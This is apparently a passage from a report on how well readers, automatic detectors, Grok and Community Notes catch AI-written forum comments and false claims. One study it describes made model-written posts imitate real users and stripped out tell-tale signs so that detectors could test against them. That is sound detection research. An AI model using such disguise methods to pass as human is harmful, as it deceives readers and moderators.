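Recognising AI-written text would protect readers if it made them more sceptical of its false claims. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, found no sign of this among 99 Polish students. Each student read one of three versions of a GPT-4-written dialogue in which someone asks for advice about exercise and mental health. One version was accurate, one made unsupported claims, such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and one invoked fictional science about electromagnetic fields from muscles. The students rated the dialogue's credibility from 1 to 7, then said whether they thought it involved an AI or only humans.

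About 62 percent of the students correctly said that it involved an AI. They gave it an average credibility of 4.11, compared with 4.18 among those who thought both speakers were human and 4.10 among those who were unsure. The students who recognized the AI had read the accurate version somewhat more often, which raised their average. After adjusting for that, their ratings were roughly 0.2 points lower than the others', a difference too small to distinguish from zero with so few people. The test also differs from a forum, where an AI comment appears under what looks like a person's name.

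The LinkedIn experiment supports the same conclusion. One of its prompts asked the model to add an idea missing from the original post. Participants flagged these posts as AI 48.6 percent of the time, more often than posts from any other prompt, yet they had already rated them significantly more trustworthy than posts the model had only refined. Detecting AI text well doesn't require fact-checking either. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy because their judges seldom seemed to rely on it.

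The students in the health study did rate the accurate dialogue higher (5.30 on average) than the two false ones (3.73 and 3.36). Those with more intellectual humility, or readiness to admit that their health beliefs might be wrong, found the false dialogues less credible (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46) but not the accurate one (−0.04). These students were no better at recognizing the AI. Rządeczka and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because they used only one dialogue of each kind and did not measure differences in education or health literacy that might explain it.

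## Automatic detectors on short political posts

Software can score every comment on a forum within seconds, which no panel of skilled readers could do. Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, and others are trained on labeled examples to recognize machine writing. Both kinds work without help from the model's developer, whereas watermark detection works only if the developer has placed a statistical pattern, the watermark, in the model's word choices.

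### Measuring predictability

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next word, then picking one of the more likely ones. It can also calculate how probable each word is in existing text. People choose words for their meaning rather than their probability, so human text usually contains more words that the model gives a low probability.

The simplest detector averages these probabilities and flags predictable text, so it can flag human writing and miss AI writing. According to Creo and Ranganath, several news outlets reported in 2023 that detectors had flagged the US Constitution as AI-generated. The Constitution appears so often in training data that every word of it is predictable. The detector can also miss AI-written text when the prompt is unusual. If GPT-4 is asked to write about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the words it produces are improbable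 to a detector that doesn't have the prompt. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls this "the capybara problem".

Better detectors compare the words in the text with what a model would have expected in the same place. Fast-DetectGPT, which Bao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), calculates this score:

d = (log p(x) − μ) ÷ σ

Here x is the text, and log p(x) is the sum of the logarithms of its words' probabilities, which is higher for more predictable text. To find μ and σ, the detector draws alternative words at each position from the model's predictions, 10,000 by default, while keeping the preceding words unchanged. μ is the average log probability of these alternatives, and σ is the typical spread of their log probabilities. The score d is how much more predictable the actual text is than a random draw from the model's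 own predictions, in units of σ.

*Glimpse* (2024), which adapts the method to models that provide only some of their probabilities, uses the example of a text that begins with "President". For the next word, the model gives "Joe" a probability of 37 percent, "Biden" 24 percent and "Donald" 11 percent. A text that keeps using the most likely word gets a high d. In Bao and colleagues' tests, human passages scored around 0 and machine passages around 3.

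Binoculars uses two closely related language models:

B = log PPL ÷ log X-PPL

The numerator, log-perplexity, is the average surprise of the words in the text under one model, where a word's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability. The denominator, cross-perplexity, is the average surprise of one model's predictions under the other model at the same positions. B therefore compares how surprising the text is with how surprising a machine's choices would have been in the same context. Machine text scores low, and Hans and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.901. The capybara passage had a higher perplexity than the average human text, but its Binoculars score was 0.73, so the detector correctly flagged it.

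Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars caught over 90 percent of ChatGPT's news articles, stories and student essays while flagging only 1 in 10,000 human texts. Later tests were much less favorable. Creo and Ranganath measured an AUC of 0.616. In *READER*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on many kinds of text, including r/ChangeMyView discussions. With one cut-off for all texts, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT were right 61 to 72 percent of the time, depending on which language model did the scoring. Separate cut-offs for each kind of text raised this to between 81 and 86 percent, so the meaning of a score can depend on whether the text is a news story or a forum argument. Even these results are generous, because Su and colleagues chose the cut-offs that worked best on the test texts, which a moderator can't do without knowing which posts are AI-written.

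### Learning from labeled examples

Developers build a trained classifier by collecting texts they know to be human- or machine-written and adjusting a language model until it predicts the right label. The model learns which features matter from these examples. OpenAI trained a well-known classifier, based on a model called RoBERTa, to recognize the output of GPT-2, and researchers still use it because it is free. Pangram, a commercial detector, is also a trained classifier. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes how Pangram divides a text into segments, scores each one, and combines the scores into an overall label. It processes short texts in a single pass.

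A classifier can use any pattern in its training data, including some that no reader would notice. This makes it powerful on similar text, but the patterns may not hold for posts from another forum or posts written by another model.

### Results on single posts

Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, tested both families on text similar to political forum posts. They took 73,521 real messages in 17 languages from Reddit and Telegram, mostly from communities about politics, news, finance or a particular country. For each message, a model wrote a substitute at the same point in the same thread, using a profile of the real user and, in half the versions, that user's comments from five similar threads. The researchers told the model to match the original's length and removed giveaways such as long dashes if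 the user had never used them.

The outside test used Fox8-23, a collection of Twitter posts by real bots and people. None of the detectors had trained on it. The table gives AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Study's own posts | Fox8-23, single posts | Fox8-23, whole accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.665 | 0.550 | 0.688 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.681 | 0.543 | 0.672 |
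| RoBERTa, trained on the study's posts | 0.969 | 0.714 | 0.972 |
| mBERT, trained on the study's posts | 0.961 | 0.720 | 0.989 |
| RoBERTa, trained on another social media dataset | 0.700 | 0.582 | 0.744 |

A near-perfect score in a developer's own test is little evidence of how well a detector will do on a forum it has never seen. The trained classifiers did extremely well on the study's own posts. The users in that test were new to them, but the machine text came from the same two models and the same procedure as their training examples. On Fox8-23, their AUC fell to about 0.72. The AUC of the classifier in the last row also fell, from 0.974 on the kind of data it had trained on to 0.582 on Fox8-23.

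The figure of 0.72 is uncertain. Fox8-23 includes only bots whose own posts revealed them, and it predates today's better models, so current bots are probably harder to detect. However, the dataset labels accounts rather than individual posts. If some of a bot's posts were not AI-written, detectors that classified those posts correctly were scored as wrong.

Judging whole accounts worked much better than judging single posts. Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of each account's posts, and with 20 posts per account their mBERT classifier had an AUC of about 0.97. This helps a moderator who suspects a prolific account, but it doesn't help catch someone who pastes in one chatbot reply a month. The researchers also say nobody should use their detector to ban accounts automatically.

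### Why short comments and new models are difficult

The Fast-DetectGPT formula separates machine text from human text better when the text is longer. The top of the fraction grows in proportion to the number of words, while the standard deviation at the bottom grows only with the square root of that number, because chance variation partly cancels out. Suppose that words in a machine-written comment are, on average, 0.3 of a single word's standard deviation more predictable than expected. A 100-word comment then scores 0.3 × √100 = 3, but a 25-word comment scores only 1.5. Human comments of either length scatter around 0, so the short machine comment is much easier to mistake for a human one. Averaging over the comments from one account works for the same reason.

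In Trokhymovych and colleagues' test, both Fast-DetectGPT and the trained RoBERTa classifier did better on longer texts. Fast-DetectGPT's AUC was 0.62 for texts of up to 50 characters and 0.78 for those over 150, while the RoBERTa classifier's rose from 0.92 to 0.99. The toll reply, at several hundred characters, would be in the group that is easier to detect, as would most of the comments that the Zurich team posted, but a one-line reply would not.

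Newer and larger models also make detection harder. A statistical detector relies on the writing model choosing words that the scoring model rates as likely, and a trained detector relies on patterns in its training data. Both become less reliable as models write more like people or their patterns change. In the social-bot study, Binoculars had an AUC of 0.73 on posts by the smaller model (8 billion parameters) and 0.61 on posts by the larger one (235 billion). Giving the model examples of the user's comments also made its posts harder to detect.

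Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) saw the same thing in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, when they had four models write Reddit posts and comments. Fast-DetectGPT's AUC was 0.88 to 0.97 for posts, which the models wrote from a title alone. For comments replying to a full post, it was 0.79 with GPT-4o and 0.55 to 0.66 with Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2. Binoculars did better on comments, but its AUC still fell from 0.94 for GPT-4o to 0.70 for GLM-5.2, the newest of the four models. All of these comments had at least 200 characters, because Ibrahim and Zaki considered shorter ones too hard to score reliably.

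### Tests of commercial detectors

In Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the commercial detectors Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI generally did better than a free RoBERTa-based detector. The study tested them on human texts and on imitations by four models. According to Chicago Booth, the texts ranged from novel excerpts of about 1,000 words to passages of under 50 words. Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long texts. On short ones, its rates of false positives and missed AI texts generally stayed below 1 percent, according to The Decoder. GPTZero and OriginalityAI also did well on longer texts but struggled with very short ones. The free detector wrongly flagged 30 to 69 percent of human texts as AI-written, according to The Decoder, while BFI's 2025 research brief of the same title gives a worst case of 78 percent.

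Jabarian and Imas suggest that an organization decide what error rate it can tolerate, then look for a detector that meets it. In their tests, only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5 percent without missing many AI texts. They declare no conflicts of interest. Their short texts were reviews, though, and people probably write reviews differently from political arguments.

Newer tests also favor Pangram. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and gave Pangram an overall score of 0.982, ahead of GPTZero at 0.909 and Originality.ai at 0.897. Originality.ai caught many AI texts but also flagged more human ones. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero correctly labeled all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts. Fifty of the human texts were Reddit posts, the texts most like forum comments. But a detector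 that wrongly flags 5 percent of Reddit posts would have about an 8 percent chance of labeling all 50 correctly, so this result cannot rule out an error rate that would matter to a moderator.

Two good detectors can also disagree. The study of American newspapers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI and 500 that it had labeled human. GPTZero labeled 108 of the supposed AI articles human and 10 of the supposed human articles AI or mixed. Nobody knew who had written the articles, so the comparison cannot show which detector was right.

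The error rate also depends on what counts as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT's release, which were very likely written by people. Both detectors rarely labeled these essays "AI". But when the researchers also counted GPTZero's "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts, its false positive rate rose about tenfold. Pangram's rate was also much higher when "mixed" counted. Epoch AI, a research group, counted only a clean "AI" verdict as a detection in its test of three commercial detectors. A moderator who treats "mixed" as proof will therefore get many more false positives than the advertised figures suggest.

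### Who gets wrongly flagged

Second-language writers who stick to familiar words and standard phrases produce text that is predictable to a language model. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that commercial detectors marked as machine-generated 48 to 76 percent of essays that non-native English speakers wrote for the TOEFL, an English test, which Hans and colleagues cite as a warning. Those detectors are now old, and Pangram's low error rates elsewhere suggest that the best current ones may do better, but a detector with a low average error rate can still have a high one for a small group. *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026) still identifies a risk of false positives in academic prose, where second-language writers rely on recurring features that make their text predictable.

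Chambers and Kelley found a smaller gap when they ran OpenAI's free RoBERTa detector on 59,947 Reddit posts. It flagged as AI-written 1.9 percent of posts by writers who were probably autistic and 1.5 percent of the other posts. That is only 4 more flags per 1,000 posts, but it makes a flag about a quarter more likely. They note that some of the flagged posts may really have been AI-written.

Many second-language writers also ask a chatbot to fix their grammar. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), Originality.AI wrongly flagged 8 percent of human-written Arabic articles. It flagged 88 percent after the models Mistral or Gemma-3 had lightly polished them. Whether these later flags are errors depends on the forum's rule, since a model edited the text but the argument and most of the wording were still the writer's.

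*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on research abstracts. Both detectors often flagged human abstracts after light AI editing, but missed nearly all AI text that had been run through software designed to disguise it. Detectors can therefore flag people who used AI to improve their grammar while missing those who deliberately hid their use of it.

### How many flags are right

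A detector's precision depends on its false positive rate as well as on how common machine-written text is. Suppose that a forum has 10,000 comments and that 5 percent of them, or 500, are machine-written. A detector with a true positive rate of 90 percent catches 450. The number of people it wrongly flags depends on its false positive rate among the other 9,500 comments:

| False positive rate | Machine comments flagged | Human comments flagged | Precision |
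|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 450 | 48 | 90% |
| 1% | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |

With a false positive rate of 5 percent, the detector correctly classifies 95 percent of human-written comments, but more than half of the comments it flags are written by humans.

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts it flags, but people often confuse it with the chance that a flag is wrong. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the blogger veryfineprint takes Pangram's advertised rate of 1 in 10,000 to mean that a flagged text has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human-written. But if only 10 of 10,000 texts were AI-written and Pangram caught 9 of them, it would also flag about one human-written text, so about 1 in 10 flags would be wrong.

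### Estimating the share of machine-written comments

Errors matter less to someone who only wants to know how common machine text is, provided that the error rates are known. The flagged comments are the machine comments that the detector caught plus the human ones it got wrong:

flagged share = true share × true positive rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Solving for the true share gives a formula known as the Rogan-Gladen correction:

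true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In the last row of the table, the detector flags 925 of the 10,000 comments, or 9.25 percent. The corrected share is (9.25 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 5 percent, which matches the true share. This correction depends on an accurate false positive rate. If the analyst believed the rate was 1 percent instead of 5, the answer would be (9.25 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1), or 9.3 percent, nearly double the true share. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) therefore estimates the detector's errors and the share of AI text together, so that uncertainty about the errors widens the final range. It also describes a more cautious method, in which researchers subtract only the false positive rate and report the result as a minimum.

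Ibrahim and Zaki's Reddit study avoids having to know the false positive rate. They wanted to know whether machine-written text had kept activity up in communities where people ask for information, such as r/legaladvice and r/personalfinance, while human users left. They compared detector scores from 2021–22 with scores from 2024–25, and then compared the change with the change in hobby communities such as r/knitting. If a detector is equally wrong in both periods, the error drops out when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is:

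extra change in machine share = extra change in average score ÷ (average machine score − average human score)

The average Fast-DetectGPT score for posts rose by 0.053 more in the informational communities than in the hobby communities. Machine-written posts scored 1.56 to 2.48 points above human ones, depending on the model, so the share of machine-written posts rose by 2.1 to 3.4 percentage points more in the informational communities.

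The 223,775 comments showed no faster rise. The difference estimated with Binoculars was −0.5 points if the machine text resembled GPT-4o's and −0.8 points if it resembled Claude Sonnet 4's, but the upper ends of the ranges were 2.2 and 3.7 points. Results from Fast-DetectGPT suggested a relative fall of 5.7 points, which the Binoculars results did not confirm.

Reddit could still have many machine-written comments. If they had become equally common in legal advice and knitting communities, the method would find no difference. It would also miss comments by models that neither detector can recognize, and it leaves out more than half of the comments in the informational communities because they were under 200 characters. But the comparison with hobby communities was necessary because the average score for posts fell in every group between the two periods. Someone looking only at raw scores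 might have concluded that machine-written posts had become rarer since ChatGPT's release.

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) examined 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, where fact-dense arguments fit better. They came from the autumn and winter of 2021–22 and 2022–23. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, liberal users' comments became more liberal, conservative users' comments became more conservative, and the discussion became less hostile. To find out whether AI was responsible, the researchers scored each comment with OpenAI's RoBERTa detector and labelled the 30 percent that looked least human "LLM-assisted".

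That rule would label 30 percent of comments as AI-assisted even if people had written all of them. Three of the study's four three-month periods also came before ChatGPT. If the periods had equal numbers of comments and 5 percent of those in the last one were machine-written, machine text would make up 1.25 percent of the sample. Even if the detector flagged all of it, only about 1 in 24 "LLM-assisted" comments would be labelled correctly.

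The share of earlier comments flagged would have approximated the missing false positive rate, because nearly all of those flags would be false positives. Suppose the cut-off flagged 29 percent of comments in each of the first three periods and 33 percent in the last, which averages 30 percent. With a true positive rate of 90 percent, the true share of AI-written comments in the last period would be (33 − 29) ÷ (90 − 29), or about 7 percent.

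The detector also seems to have worked badly on these r/politics comments. On average, it rated them only 28.6 percent likely to be human-written, although most were older than ChatGPT. Yet the same kind of detector flagged under 2 percent of Chambers and Kelley's Reddit posts. The r/politics comments averaged 34 words, which may explain part of the difference.

Wang and colleagues say that their labels are only probabilities, that other cut-offs give similar results, and that random errors average out over millions of comments. But the errors are unlikely to be random, since the detector tends to pick out longer and more predictable comments. Their finding that "LLM-assisted" comments echo the post they answer may therefore describe a kind of human comment that was common long before ChatGPT. Their main findings, about polarization and hostility, don't depend on the labels.

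### Recognizing persuasion

A moderator might care more about whether a comment is manipulative than about who wrote it. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can tell persuasive text from non-persuasive text. Their benchmark, Persuaficial, contains about 65,000 AI-written texts in six languages. Four models produced these texts from persuasive news articles, X posts by diplomats and officials, and r/ChangeMyView comments. The models paraphrased the originals, rewrote them to be more forceful or more subtle, or wrote new persuasive text from a one-sentence summary. The same four models then judged whether texts were persuasive.

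F1 combines precision and the true positive rate into one number between 0 and 1. On English texts, the judges' F1 was about 10 percent higher for text written from a summary than for human persuasion. It was about 5 percent higher for forceful rewrites and about 20 percent lower for subtle ones. On news, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.74 for human text, 0.90 for text written from a summary and 0.40 for subtle rewrites.

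Half of the texts in each test were persuasive, so a judge that flagged every text would have a precision of 0.5 and a true positive rate of 1, giving a baseline F1 of 0.667. On human comments from r/ChangeMyView, the four judges scored between 0.62 and 0.67, no better than this baseline. For AI versions of those comments, the best score was 0.71, and for subtle rewrites all four judges fell below the baseline. Almost everyone on that forum is trying to persuade someone, so the comments labeled persuasive may differ little from the rest.

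The high scores on other text may also be partly due to authorship. The persuasive AI texts seem to have been compared with non-persuasive human texts, so a judge could have scored higher by responding to machine style rather than persuasion.

Fact-dense replies are probably among the harder cases for detectors. The subtle rewrites contained more plain statements and more hedges, such as "might", than the human originals. The toll reply is also mostly plain statements, and its claim about traffic deaths misleads without loaded language. Even a perfect persuasion detector would treat honest and dishonest arguments alike, because both are meant to persuade.

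### A detector that points to suspicious details

TELL, the detector that Creo and Ranganath built, seems to come closer to checking facts. It gives a score, marks phrases that influenced its verdict, and explains each one. One of their examples is a short passage about a "Federal Student Homework Equity Act of 2018", whose section 47(b)(12) supposedly requires teachers to give students exactly 36 hours of rest after a long essay. Both the law and the court case cited in support are invented. TELL rates the passage 92 percent likely to be AI-written, notes that the citation "reads as invented authority", and marks "exactly 36 hours" as false precision. Pangram also labels the passage correctly but doesn't indicate which parts to look at.

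Another example cites an invented report in which 88.4 percent of learners become more creative after teachers put up inspirational posters. Pangram labels this passage human, while TELL labels it AI and marks the report's name and the decimal.

TELL reaches these verdicts without looking anything up. It can flag an error that contradicts what its underlying model has learned, as it does with a passage that calls Berlin the capital of France. But it has to judge an obscure law by how it looks, and real laws look the same as invented ones. Section 230(c)(1) of the Communications Decency Act, for example, is real and just as specific as the invented section. A false figure can also look ordinary, like the toll reply's $900 million, a plain round number that looks no more suspicious than the correct $550 million.

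TELL's training does not fix this, because Creo and Ranganath rewarded it for explanations that another language model, Grok-4.1-Fast, found credible. A credible explanation can still be wrong about whether a law exists. In their evaluation, TELL's explanations beat those of human experts in 72 percent of comparisons, but the judges were again language models. TELL also treats a false statement as a sign of machine authorship, although people make false statements too.

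Explanations can make a wrong verdict harder to reject, because people may stick to a model's answer once they have read its reasons, according to research cited by Creo and Ranganath. The marked phrases are more useful as a list of things to check. A reader who sees the homework law highlighted knows what to look up, but still has to look it up.

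## Checking the claims with Grok and by hand

Since March 2025, users of the social network X who doubt a claim have been able to tag Grok, the platform's chatbot, in a reply and get a public answer. By early 2026, the answer typically arrived within a minute. According to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*, the most common message people sent Grok in the first six months was "@grok is this true?" If the toll reply appeared on X, tagging Grok would probably be the first check anyone made.

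### Who asks Grok, and why

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 requests from Grok's first three months on X. Only about 18 percent were requests to verify something, while 37 percent were for general information. Politics was the most common subject. The paper also reports that 77 percent of users asked only once, but it used a random sample of requests, in which a regular user could easily appear only once.

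Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Grok in the Wild*, studied 41,735 English-language exchanges with Grok from later in 2025. Users wanted a fact-check in 21.7 percent of them, wanted support for their own argument in 18.9 percent, and argued with Grok itself in 13.5 percent. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, found that people who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats. The opposite is true of people who ask Perplexity, a rival chatbot that also answers on X.

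Some of the questions put to Grok are attacks. In *‘Grok, is this true?’*, Paisana, Couraceiro and colleagues (2026) read 525 replies that called on Grok under posts by Portuguese parties and their leaders before the May 2025 election. They classed only 12.8 percent as seeking information. Another 31 percent moralized about a politician or stereotyped a political group, for example by asking how many lies a party leader told per day. They classed 47 percent as innuendo, but this category included every post whose tone they could not determine, so the share of sincere questions may be higher than 12.8 percent.

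Users often argue with Grok's verdicts. In Mei and colleagues' sample, some accused Grok of serving the mainstream media or its owner, Elon Musk, and others corrected it about recent events. Grok usually defended its answer but sometimes apologized and changed it. People may still find it safer to correct someone through Grok. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks* (2026) compares 50 such corrections with 50 that people wrote themselves. People responded with personal attacks to 72 percent of the human corrections and to none of Grok's. The sample is small, and people may call on Grok in different kinds of arguments than those in which they write their own corrections.

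Even a correct answer from Grok reaches only a tiny fraction of the people who saw the claim. Half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours, while the posts that started the conversations had a median of about 39,000.

### How far to trust the verdict

In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests that used phrases such as "is this true" in January and February 2026. Of the 24,439 posts for which they had an answer, Grok called 40 percent true and 38 percent false, gave a mixed verdict on 20 percent and declined to judge the rest. Grok evidently does not just confirm or reject whatever people show it, but these figures do not measure how often it is right.

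Renault and colleagues compared Grok with professional fact-checkers. In the latest version of their study, which Wack and Warren cite, three fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time. The gap was wider in an earlier version with 100 posts, at 54.5 percent versus 64.0 percent.

These figures don't mean that Grok is wrong four times in ten, because no checker can agree with all professionals if they agree with each other on only six posts in ten. Many disagreements are also matters of degree. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating 52.6 percent of the time, but they gave opposite ratings, one true and the other false, in only 13.6 percent of cases. The software in the 2025 persuasion experiments matched fact-checkers more closely, but on claims picked to vary widely in accuracy.

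A bigger problem for someone in an argument is that Grok often gives no evidence they can check. In Wack and Warren's sample, 30 percent of the answers named a source or included a link, 60 percent referred to unnamed reports or searches, and 10 percent cited nothing.

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But in an earlier experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, people believed true headlines less when the model mislabeled them as false, even though it identified 90 percent of false headlines.

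### Community Notes and its AI writers

X's other checking system, Community Notes, relies on volunteers who write and rate short corrections. A note appears under a post only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. The notes that appear seem reliable. Medical professionals judged 98 percent of those on COVID-19 vaccines accurate, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). But notes have historically appeared after about 80 percent of a post's engagement has happened.

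Community Notes would be little help with the toll reply. Wack and Warren found a displayed note on 3.3 percent of the original posts that people had asked Grok about, and on one of 5,384 replies. X also doesn't display notes that confirm a post, so even if volunteers verified the 11 percent traffic figure, other readers would not see their note.

In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe an AI writer that their team at X built on Grok models. In June 2026 it produced 52 percent of the notes that X displayed. Human ratings still decide which notes appear. Before an AI writer can submit notes for rating, at least 95 percent of its trial notes must have links that open. Other automated tests check for abuse and predict whether raters will find the notes helpful, but none of the admission tests checks whether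 the linked page supports the note.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared 1,614 AI-written notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts in a three-month field test. Raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI notes, but their helpfulness ratings don't directly measure accuracy.

Since February 2026, X has also had Grok draft some Community Notes and revise them in response to volunteers' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that Grok was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected facts or added context. The revisions made the notes more helpful, but X still displayed these notes less often than those written by people or AI alone. A major reason was that too few people rated them.

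### Where automatic checking fails

Claims about recent events are difficult to check because reliable reports may not exist yet. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, questions Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini just before it publishes its own checks. It found multiple errors. Some models said footage came from Iran or Israel when it did not. Full Fact warns against relying on chatbots during breaking news.

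The wording of a question also affects how accurate the answer is. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 questions about that day's news. Many scored above 90 percent on multiple-choice questions but did much worse when a question contained a slightly false premise. Asking "How much did the toll raise after costs in its first year?" is therefore safer than asking why it raised $900 million.

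Results also vary with the claims that researchers choose. In January 2026, 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28 percent of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Chatbots did better in a later test with 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda. They did surprisingly well* (2026).

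A source can exist without supporting the claim. If the toll reply had linked its $900 million figure to the MTA's anniversary press release, the link would have opened a page that includes the toll's revenue but gives a different number. Software that only checks whether the link works would not detect the mismatch.

Even with web search, an AI model may not find or use the right evidence. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Web search and step-by-step reasoning were not enough to make the models reliable, but giving them carefully selected evidence helped. The test was demanding because the models had to choose among six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire" (Stanford Cyber Policy Center, *AI Chatbots Struggle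 at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*).

Checking only whether a claim is true can let misleading claims pass. In 37 percent of the displayed notes on posts that Grok had judged true, volunteers did not dispute the main claim but objected to its framing, missing context, outdated information or a minor detail. For the toll reply, checking how much of the fall in New York traffic deaths happened inside the toll zone would be more useful than checking whether deaths fell 19 percent.

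The checker may also make the same errors as the writer. Grok 4.20 was one of the persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 contest, and X's AI note writer uses the same model, so one model could both make a claim and check it. Checking will probably catch a random guess, since a model without reliable information about a birthday may give a different date each time. But two models that learned the same mistake, or found the same unreliable page, would give the same wrong answer, though it is unclear how often this happens. Agreement between chatbots is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who consulted different records.

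### Checking the toll reply by hand

A reader checking the reply by hand can start by splitting it into claims and asking how much the argument depends on each one.

| Claim | What the reply loses if it is false | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| 11 percent fewer vehicles | Its most direct evidence of a benefit | The MTA, which runs the toll |
| Traffic deaths down 19 percent | The suggestion that the toll saves lives | The city's transportation department |
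| Fewest deaths ever recorded | Very little | The same department |
| $900 million after costs | The size of the benefit to transit | The MTA |
| A study followed 1,140 stores | Its only evidence that "the shops are fine" | The journal |
| Sales up 6.2 percent | The same | The study itself |

The reply is to someone who said the toll had done nothing but rob drivers. One real benefit is enough to refute that, and the traffic figure alone could do so. The revenue figure is less useful against this opponent, who would probably see the revenue as money stolen from drivers.

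The next step is to confirm that the sources exist. The reply cites only one, the Halvorsen and Pruitt study. Failing to find the paper proves little, but if the journal can't be found either, that is much stronger evidence that the study doesn't exist. A real journal needs authors and readers to find it, and it should have a publisher, a website and other articles. For the remaining claims, the reader has to work out who would have collected the numbers, or ask the commenter for a link.

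Then the reader has to open the source and compare it with the claim, including the place, the period and what was counted. The MTA's release settles two claims, because it confirms the 11 percent figure and puts net revenue at a little over $550 million.

The last step is to look for missing context, for example by asking what figure an honest opponent would want to see. For the deaths claim, that would be the number of deaths inside the zone, or at least the numbers by borough, which show that most of the decline happened outside Manhattan.

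After these checks, the reply still answers the original complaint well. The toll reduced traffic and raised money for transit, though almost $350 million less than the figure in the reply. The claim about shops no longer has any evidence behind it, and the citywide fall in deaths is weak evidence of the toll's effect.

### How much a spot check can find

A long argument may contain too many claims to check them all. If a share f of the claims is false and a reader checks k of them at random, then:

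chance of finding at least one false claim ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^k

Each checked claim has a probability of 1 − f of being true, so the chance that all k are true is (1 − f)^k. The last two columns below use error rates from the preprint on the 2025 persuasion experiments, which were 19 percent for all claims and 29.7 percent for those in the most persuasive conversations.

| Claims checked | 5% false | 19% false | 29.7% false |
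|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19% | 30% |
| 3 | 14% | 47% | 65% |
| 5 | 23% | 65% | 83% |
| 10 | 40% | 88% | 97% |

Checking five claims is likely to expose a text with many false ones, but if 19 percent of a text's claims are false, all five will be true about 35 percent of the time.

For short texts, the formula slightly understates the chance of finding a false claim, because a reader won't check the same claim twice. Three of the six claims in the toll reply are false, so checking two at random finds at least one false claim 80 percent of the time, while the formula gives 75 percent.

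Other assumptions make the formula too optimistic. One is that the checker recognizes every false claim. If they recognize only half, the chance of catching a false claim in five checks at an error rate of 19 percent falls from 65 to 39 percent. False claims may also cluster in certain texts. If half of all texts had no false claims and the other half had 38 percent, the average would still be 19 percent, but five checks of a randomly chosen text would find a false claim only 45 percent of the time. The formula also doesn't cover claims that are true but misleading.

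Readers usually check the claims that look suspicious or are easy to look up, rather than a random sample. This may find errors faster, but it gives a poor estimate of how accurate the other claims are. Someone who mainly wants to know whether the conclusion holds should start with the claims it depends on.

### What one false claim shows

Finding one false claim is a reason to trust a commenter's other claims less, but it doesn't prove them false. Suppose half of all commenters are careful and get 5 percent of their claims wrong, while the other half are careless and get 40 percent wrong. Before any checks, a claim by an unknown commenter has a 22.5 percent chance of being false. If a randomly chosen claim turns out to be false, there is an 89 percent chance that the commenter is careless. The chance that their next claim is false rises to 36 percent, so that claim is still more likely to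 be true than false.

The kind of error also matters. Someone can get $900 million by misreading a table, but misreading is unlikely to produce a nonexistent journal. An invented source is a good reason to stop accepting the writer's other claims without checking them, but it doesn't affect the traffic figure once a reader has confirmed it with the MTA.

### Why checking costs more than writing

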